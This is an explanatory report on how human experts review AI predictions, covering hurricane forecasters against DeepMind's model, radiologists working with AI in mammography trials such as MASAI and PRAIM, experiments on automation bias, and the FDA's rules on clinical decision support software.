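By 2026 forecasters had a season's results to guide them, but they still fell behind DeepMind's model. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures up to September 6 from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. They show DeepMind leading on track in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, by as much as 30% at five days. These figures are preliminary, and the final ones may be less favorable to DeepMind. In November 2025, Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) cited Franklin's analyses as showing DeepMind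 ahead on both track and intensity in both oceans, but the final report for that season has HCCA ahead of it on eastern Pacific intensity at every lead time. The Atlantic sample for 2026 is also small, with 10 named storms and one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

That hurricane, Isaias, came ashore near Destin, Florida, on October 9. Meszaros reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that conventional models initially pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The main physics-based ensembles also predicted landfall a full day or more too late, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026). Blending old and new models would have shifted the forecast west. In such a case the forecaster has to decide which models to believe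 instead of relying on an average.

Some of the gap is deliberate. A model's forecasts can swing back and forth from one run to the next, and forecasters prefer to adjust gradually until they are sure that a shift is real. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were substantially lower than the Center's, but DeepMind's early forecasts jumped around far more. Lowry writes that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness because officials find a stable forecast easier to act on. It is unclear how much accuracy the Center loses this way.

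### What they add to intensity forecasts

Forecasters do better on wind speed. These are the average errors for the Atlantic in 2025, in knots (one knot is 1.15 miles per hour):

| | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| GFS | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 32.2 |
| HCCA | 9.2 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| Official forecast | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
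| Google DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 |

The official forecast and DeepMind performed about equally well, and both clearly outperformed HCCA at two and three days. In the eastern Pacific, forecasters beat DeepMind at every lead time but only matched the best consensus aids.

Forecasters' most distinctive contribution is in predicting rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Among storms that intensified rapidly between 2023 and 2025, forecasters detected more cases than the models did and had a higher critical success index. This index divides correct forecasts of rapid intensification by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms, so constantly predicting rapid intensification does not guarantee a high score. The comparison leaves out storms that never intensified rapidly, so false alarms for those storms are not counted.

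In October 2025, forecasters gave almost three days' notice that Hurricane Melissa would hit Jamaica at Category 5, the highest hurricane category. The Center's director, Michael Brennan, says in Ocean News' *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season to End with Seasonal Activity Predicted Ranges* (2025) that their intensity forecasts were more accurate than any model's at nearly every lead time. The forecasters had help from the AI models, which Hogsett credits with identifying the storm's likely track and intensity very early.

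Forecasters also need to know a model's weaknesses, because a model that predicts a storm's track well may be seriously wrong about its winds. In 2025, the European Centre's AI model predicted tracks well but underestimated storms' strength so badly that its intensity forecasts were worse than simple climatology. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026, but only for the single run and not for the ensemble, which forecasters rely on more.

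### Hurricane Otis

In October 2023, Hurricane Otis strengthened from 55 knots to 145 in 21 hours and then hit Acapulco, Mexico, at 140 knots, or about 160 miles per hour. Neither the models nor the forecasters had predicted anything close to that strengthening. *Tropical Cyclone Report, Hurricane Otis* (Reinhart and Reinhart, 2024) reports at least 52 deaths and estimates the damage at $12–16 billion.

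There was an early clue. About 28 hours before landfall, the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 7* (2023) noted a ring in microwave images of the storm, which can accompany rapid intensification. None of the models showed it happening, apparently because of dry air and wind shear, a change of wind with height that can pull a storm apart. The forecaster stayed on the high side of the guidance. Later forecasts went as follows:

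| Hours before landfall | Estimated winds at the time (knots) | Highest winds forecast (knots) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 55 | 75 |
| 16 | 60 | 80 |
| 10 | 110 | 120 |
| 4 | 140 | 140 |

Sixteen hours before landfall, the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 9* (2023) already forecast a stronger storm than most of the models did. Then an Air Force aircraft flew into the eye and measured winds near 110 knots. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 10* (2023) raised the forecast by 40 knots and urged people to rush to finish their preparations. When Blake's *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 12* (2023) described a "nightmare scenario", landfall was less than four hours away.

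The forecasters departed from the models in the right direction each time, but by far too little. Their average 48-hour intensity error for Otis was 51.7 knots, compared with 30.0 for the baseline, a skill of −72%. Most of the models had larger errors, including the GFS at 62.7 knots and a consensus of intensity models at 55.8. Review reduced the error by a few knots when the models were wrong by more than 50.

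The ring and the 1 in 4 chance of rapid strengthening seem like stronger grounds for a bolder forecast in hindsight than they would have at the time. If the index is accurate, a forecaster who predicted rapid intensification at every 1 in 4 chance would be wrong about three times out of four. An increase of 30 knots, the minimum that counts as rapid, would have taken Otis only from 55 knots to 85. Only a few members of the European and US ensembles had Otis reaching even Category 1 before the coast, according to Moody's *Otis becomes Mexico's strongest landfalling Pacific hurricane on record*.

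For most of Otis's approach, the forecasters had little evidence independent of the models. There was no radar coverage, and no ship reported storm-force winds. Satellite estimates on the afternoon before landfall ranged from 60 to 90 knots when the true figure was probably 100, because the standard technique limits how fast its estimates can rise. Once the aircraft supplied independent evidence, the forecasters overrode the models without hesitation. An experienced reviewer can correct a model when the reviewer has information the model lacks.

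### Why this review is easy to evaluate

Hurricane forecasting is unusually well suited to judging reviewers. The Center records the official forecast and the models' forecasts for the same storm and hour before the outcome is known. The outcome arrives within days, and evacuations and other responses don't change it, whereas dam operators on the Skagit altered the flood that forecasters were trying to predict.

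The results are public too. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page lists the errors of individual official forecasts from 1970 to 2025. The Center also reports whether it met its accuracy targets, and in 2025 it narrowly missed its Atlantic goal of 52 nautical miles for 48-hour track error. The Center's own tables therefore clearly showed DeepMind's advantage on track after one season. The system is not completely independent, since the Center also draws the best track used to judge its forecasts, and its wind estimates are uncertain by about 10%. It also measures only the forecast, not whether people understood the warning or got out in time.

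### From the forecast to a decision

Public officials decide separately how to respond. The Mexican government issued a hurricane warning covering Acapulco 21 hours before Otis's tropical-storm-force winds arrived, but the warning was for a much weaker storm. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher in Miami, said in Castanet's *Turbocharged Otis caught forecasters and Mexico off-guard. Scientists aren't sure why* that people would respond to a tropical storm forecast by doing little more than moving light furniture indoors and taking down wind chimes.

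Under the cost-loss rule, an emergency manager may reasonably prepare for a worse storm than the official forecast, but only if the manager knows how likely that storm is. For Hurricane Otis, the forecast discussion included the 1 in 4 chance of rapid strengthening, but the key messages for the public did not.

The Center publishes a cone for the storm's track, made of circles around the forecast positions. Each circle is large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the past five years, so the storm's centre can be expected to fall outside it about one time in three. The cone doesn't show the storm's strength or how far its winds reach, and a town outside it may still need to evacuate.

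Emergency managers who wait get a much narrower forecast cone. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circles used to draw the cone have a radius of 200 nautical miles at five days and 62 at two. But US forecasters issue hurricane watches only about 48 hours before tropical-storm-force winds arrive, and warnings about 36 hours before. An official whose evacuation takes more than 48 hours has to order it before forecasters issue either one.

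## Radiologists and AI in breast cancer screening

Radiologists who clear a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, may not find out for two years that they missed a cancer. Cancers are also rare in screening, with ordinary Swedish programmes finding about 5 per 1,000 women. In a large randomised trial, radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers than those working without it, while doing 44% fewer readings. In experiments, however, radiologists often accept wrong AI suggestions. These findings are compatible, mainly because AI in screening catches cancers that radiologists miss much more often than the reverse.

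### Double reading and the ways AI enters it

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which the second reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. In Germany the two radiologists work independently, while in southern Sweden the second sees the first one's assessment. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

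Both readers still miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of the last. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis. When radiologists look back at the earlier mammograms, about 20–30% of these cancers show highly suspicious signs, so better reading could have caught those. But double reading already takes a great deal of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

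AI can enter this process in several ways, which leave radiologists with different amounts to review:

| Use of AI | What radiologists still review |
|---|---|
| Sorting scans by risk | Every scan, but only one radiologist reads the lower-risk ones |
| Marking suspicious areas | Every scan, and every mark |
| Replacing one reader | Every scan once, and disputed scans again in a meeting |
| Acting as a third reader | Every scan twice, and extra scans that the AI sends to a meeting |
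| Clearing normal scans | Only the scans that the AI does not clear |

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) used AI both to sort mammograms and to mark suspicious areas on them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Only 172 women opted out.

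The software, Transpara, gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read scans that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas but hid the marks until the radiologist had read the scan. It put an extra flag on about the top 1% of scans, and the radiologists had instructions to recall women whose scans had this flag unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

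Lång and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the risk score from the start, to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans scored as low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on scans scored as high-risk.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancer results after two years of follow-up.

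| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Invasive cancers among these | 270 | 217 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

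Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, counting interval cancers as missed. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall.

The main outcome was the interval cancer rate. The researchers wanted to show that AI would not raise it by more than 20%, and they succeeded. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of 18%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, which is too strong. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction non-significant.

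The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Chance may account for some of this difference. If it doesn't, most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within that time. Some would have grown until the next screening, and finding those early is a benefit. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case screening led to unnecessary treatment. The higher sensitivity doesn't show which of these happened more often, because the 76 extra detections would have raised it from 73.8% to 78.4% even if AI had prevented no interval cancers.

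The types of cancer detected are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which have not invaded nearby tissue and are the most likely to be harmless. The AI group also had 21 more invasive cancers of subtypes with a poorer prognosis. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

Because the assignment was random, the AI-supported procedure very probably caused the higher detection. The trial can't show which part was responsible, because it tested the scores, marks and single reading together. It also had no group in which AI worked alone, so it did not measure how much the radiologists added. They clearly filtered out many of the flagged cases, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women whose scans had the extra flag. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls, an increase of more than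 a third, although some of those extra women may have had cancer.

All 16 radiologists in the MASAI trial worked at one hospital unit, and 14 had more than five years of experience. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, no other randomised trial has shown higher cancer detection. Newer software may change the results less than expected. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one on Norwegian scans. The later version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the share stayed at about 45%.

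### PRAIM and other designs

The German PRAIM study was larger than MASAI but observational. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read the scans. Two radiologists read each scan, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI for that scan. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI viewer.

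The software tagged 57% of scans as normal. It also provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist first read these scans without help. If the radiologist judged one unsuspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist could then change the assessment or reject the alert.

After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. Recalls were about the same. The raw increase was only about 8%, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment. Some radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their work list, read those scans in the AI viewer, and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. To correct for this, the researchers gave more weight to scans that could plausibly have ended up in either group, given the radiologists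 involved and the AI's prediction. A placebo test and several other checks supported the result. PRAIM is still weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial, though MASAI's results also support its finding.

PRAIM gives separate figures for cases where the software's alerts corrected radiologists and cases where radiologists corrected the software. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the second radiologist might have caught a few. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans in the AI group that the software had tagged as normal. That is one cancer for every 7,745 scans, with about 95 recalls per cancer. At the average of 39 seconds per scan, one radiologist would need 84 hours to find one such cancer.

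Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans the software tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read. Whether that would be better depends on how one weighs missing 20 women's cancers against avoiding nearly 2,000 recalls and saving radiologists a great deal of time. The calculation also doesn't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

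In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists and AI read the same women's scans. AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. Because of this paired design, differences between groups of women can't explain the result. But as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results. The study therefore tested the value of an additional reader, and provides little evidence about how AI affects a radiologist's own judgement.

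### Experiments with wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested that judgement directly. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed the suggested categories came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

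The table shows the share of scans that radiologists put in the correct category. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The last column is calculated from the two before it, for a set with 28 correct AI suggestions and 12 incorrect ones.

| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
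| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Somebody who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. Compared with that, review by the two less experienced groups made the results worse, and review by the most experienced group barely improved them. In terms of the earlier formula, even the very experienced radiologists caught under half of the errors and changed about 18% of the correct suggestions. The 18% figure probably exaggerates the harm, because competent radiologists can disagree by one category.

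The study is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to clinical practice because its system was simulated, its 30% error rate was far higher than a screening programme could accept, and many radiologists have since worked with real AI. It remains good evidence that expertise alone does not prevent automation bias. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later experiment with nine readers of brain scans, found a stronger effect of experience. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases.

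### Why combining can be worse than dividing

People can misuse a prediction in ways other than automation bias. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The study measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

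The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They moved their estimates towards its predictions, but on average this did not make them more accurate. The predictions improved their assessments when the AI gave a very low probability of disease, and worsened them when it gave an uncertain, middle-range probability. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve accuracy. The radiologists therefore had useful information to add, and an ideal combination of their assessments with the AI's would have been more accurate than either alone.

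To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their estimates. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of disease:

final log-odds = *d* × (radiologist's own log-odds) + *b* × (evidence from the AI)

In an ideal combination, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the evidence from the AI includes only what it adds to the radiologist's own knowledge. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. That mistake alone would be fairly harmless, because their assessments would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. Radiologists did more damage by treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

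Suppose a disease is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 30% probability of disease. The AI, responding to the same shadow, gives 40%. If the AI has detected nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 30%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence multiplies the odds by 6, because the odds at 40% are six times the odds at 10%, and arrives at 72%. Even if the radiologist gives the AI a weight of only 0.26, the result is about 41%. The radiologists in the experiment behaved as if a missed disease was about twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies ordering follow-up when the probability exceeds one-third. By that standard, the radiologist would not order follow-up at 30% but would at 41%, even though the AI added no new evidence.

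In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this mistake "correlation neglect" and analyse how the overlap between human and AI knowledge determines whether AI advice helps or harms.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it is usually best to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. The AI should take the cases where its prediction is clear, and radiologists should take the uncertain ones. If missing a disease is considered harmful enough, radiologists would handle about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists were also slightly slower when they used the AI.

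*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a related fact-checking experiment that led to a similar division. People would still see the prediction in uncertain cases, but showing it added almost nothing in the experiment. The exact division in the radiology study should not be applied to mammography, because it depends on one older chest X-ray model and on cases outside live practice. Training might also correct the mistakes, which would make showing radiologists the prediction worthwhile much more often.

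### Reconciling the trial with the experiments

A screening programme can do well even if its radiologists are poor at catching the AI's errors, provided the AI makes few errors that matter. Of the first 39,996 women in MASAI's AI group, 30,464 had scores from 1 to 7, and radiologists found only six cancers among them. The radiologists therefore had few chances to correct a falsely low score. By contrast, nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were wrong.

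The order of work also differed, because PRAIM's safety net appeared only after the radiologist had made a judgement, and MASAI hid its marks until then. Both arrangements give much of the protection of an independent second reading. MASAI's visible risk scores did not give that protection. But if trust in low scores had led radiologists to miss many more cancers, those should have appeared as interval cancers over the next two years. There was no sign of an increase, although the confidence interval is compatible with a modest one.

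In PRAIM, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 scans tagged normal in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group. The tags may have made them less attentive, but the evidence is weak because the rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers and the radiologists chose which scans to read with AI. They also recalled slightly more of the women whose scans were tagged normal in the AI group than in the control group, which does not suggest inattention.

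Trust can also grow with use. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully, and agreement rates can't distinguish between the two. Patient mortality did not change, but mortality is a crude measure of whether radiologists still catch errors.

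### Loss of unaided skill

Radiologists can correct AI only as long as they can read scans without it. The main evidence that this ability may fade comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a Polish study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. A drop of that size would matter to patients, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as changes in the patients or the doctors' workload.

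MASAI offers some indirect evidence on whether working with AI weakens radiologists' unaided reading of mammograms. The same radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. If their unaided reading had got worse, detection in the control group would have fallen, making the AI look better than it was. The control group's detection rate was 5.0 per 1,000, about the same as in the programme before the trial. But the trial enrolled women for only 20 months, and the radiologists still read without AI in about half their sessions. If a programme used AI in every session, radiologists would lose that practice, and there would be no control group whose detection rate could reveal a decline.

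## US law on medical software whose advice a clinician can check

In the United States, software that works from a patient's written record can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can review the basis for its advice. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, decides how to apply it. Software that analyses mammograms is still a medical device, however carefully radiologists check its output. The exemption is based on the assumption that a clinician who can check advice is a reasonable safeguard against bad advice, which recent experiments suggest is only partly true.

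### The four criteria

All four criteria concern the purpose for which a developer intends the software. To be exempt, the software must:

1. not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor
2. display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline
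3. support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease
4. enable that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, "so that it is not the intent" that the professional rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient

Software that fails any of these criteria is a device, and its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. Software that advises patients directly always fails the third criterion, which covers only advice to professionals.

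To meet the fourth criterion, the developer must intend to make review possible and must not intend clinicians to rely mainly on the software. The test does not cover what clinicians actually do, so as the statute is worded, a product could stay exempt even if most of its users accepted every recommendation within seconds. Some state laws on insurance denials, by contrast, require a clinician to make the decision.

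Since intentions are hard to observe, regulators look mainly at what the developer discloses. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) recommends that developers state the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients. They should also list the inputs it needs and explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data and study results. For each patient, the output should include the relevant details and flag missing or unexpected data. Developers may take another approach if it also allows independent review. The FDA adds that some developers may need to run usability tests, which is the closest it comes to asking for evidence about behaviour. Such tests could show that clinicians can check the advice without showing that they will.

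### Two of the FDA's examples

One exempt program in the guidance lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It compares the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics in the patient's record with practice guidelines. The doctor can see which guidelines it uses, how the patient meets the criteria for each option, and whether any expected information was missing. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor has the training to understand the guidelines.

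Another program suggests follow-up options after a yearly mammogram. It also works from the written record, including the radiologist's report, and gives the doctor a list for a decision that is not urgent. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and supplies a summary of its performance. The FDA still treats it as a device because the doctor cannot tell which information the program took from the record or the report, or which variables mattered most for a recommendation. The developer also has not disclosed whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity, so the doctor cannot judge whether the results apply to a particular patient.

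This contrast does not depend on accuracy, and the mammogram program could be the more accurate of the two. Its developer could probably make it exempt by disclosing more, without changing the algorithm. Doctors would still check the two programs differently, though both kinds of checking would count as reviewing the basis under the fourth criterion. A doctor who doubts the kidney program can open the guideline and repeat the comparison. With the mammogram program, the doctor could learn how well it performed on average and which variables it weighed, but could not repeat a calculation based on 100,000 cases.

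If the mammogram program analysed the X-ray itself, it would fail the first criterion. Neither disclosure nor a second reader could make up for that, because software must meet all four criteria. The FDA interprets analysis to include enhancing an image, measuring something in it, marking a suspected nodule or ranking possible diagnoses by appearance. Transpara, the software in the MASAI trial, analyses images in this way, so the number of radiologists who read each scan would not change its status. Software that analyses heart traces or genetic sequences also fails the first criterion. So does software that analyses glucose readings taken every 30 minutes by a continuous monitor, because these count as a pattern, whereas a single laboratory result counts as medical information.

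This result is slightly odd, because a radiologist looking at a mammogram has the raw evidence and is better placed to check the software than a family doctor who receives a risk estimate. The FDA notes that it has regulated image-analysis products as devices for many years, and Congress did not change that.

### How the guidance changed in 2026

The FDA has changed how strictly it applies the statute. Its 2022 guidance made the exemption considerably narrower than a 2019 draft had, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) lists the conditions that the FDA read into the third criterion, including bans on specific outputs and on support for time-critical decisions. The FDA relaxed some of these conditions on January 6, 2026, and made a small correction on January 29.

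| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Time-critical decision | Fails the third criterion | Fails the fourth, because the clinician has too little time to review the basis |
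| Automation bias | A reason to prefer a list of options to a single output | A reason to consider urgency and the level of automation when judging whether review is possible |
| Disclosure | Purpose, inputs, logic or methods, data, validation and patient details | Much the same, but a summary of the general approach is enough, and developers should avoid overloading the reader |

The change on single recommendations is the most important for developers. The FDA would now not enforce its device rules against a program that recommends one approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The program is still legally a device, so the FDA could resume enforcement. Without FDA review before sale, the developer will usually be the one who judges that only one option is appropriate.

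The change on urgency matters less in practice. A program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the lighter policy, but it remains under full oversight if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm also remains a device. BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports regulatory attorney Brad Thompson's complaint that the 2022 rule on time-critical decisions had no basis in the statute. The new reasoning is easier to defend because the statute does require independent review, which a clinician with no time can't carry out.

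In 2022, the FDA said that automation bias may occur when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, according to NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*. The FDA's 2026 guidance leaves out that comparison.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

The fourth criterion is useful only if information about a recommendation helps clinicians recognise a bad one. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from short written cases. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.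 A randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

With the standard model and its explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. With the biased model it fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not make up for the loss. The models and explanations are now dated, and the software would have been a device anyway because it worked on images. Still, the study is early evidence that an explanation can fail to reveal a bad prediction.

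Written explanations from language models might work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Output with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no help. A diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

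Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors detect errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with a list of possible diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the wrong diagnosis in 80% of cases with the list, where it came first, but in about 30% with step-by-step reasoning and about 31% with little or no explanation. The comparison is rough because the three outputs were not wrong on the same cases, but reasoning seems to have done almost nothing to help radiologists reject a wrong answer. Part of its advantage came from better advice, as GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The result for lists also weakens the FDA's 2022 argument that several options protect doctors from automation bias.

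The most direct test of the FDA's idea is to give physicians sources along with the advice and let them judge whether the sources support it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 written questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own answer.

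Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. What they made of the passages was closely related to whether they changed their minds:

| | A passage seemed to support the model | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

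These physicians had read the sources and rated each one, yet in 15 of 23 cases they still gave up a correct answer, apparently because they took a passage on the right topic as proof. Checking worked when the sources plainly failed to support the model's answer. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomize the quality of the passages, so harder questions may explain some of the pattern.

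Language models raise a further problem for the fourth criterion. The reasoning or source that a model displays may not be what produced its answer, so even a doctor who reviews it carefully may not be reviewing the basis for the recommendation.

### Trials with correct and erroneous advice

In other trials, researchers planted errors in the advice to measure the harm directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

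The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the whole adjusted gap came from the three flawed cases, physicians lost about 28 points on those. Physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70% did. There was no group without AI, so some of the gap reflects the absence of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

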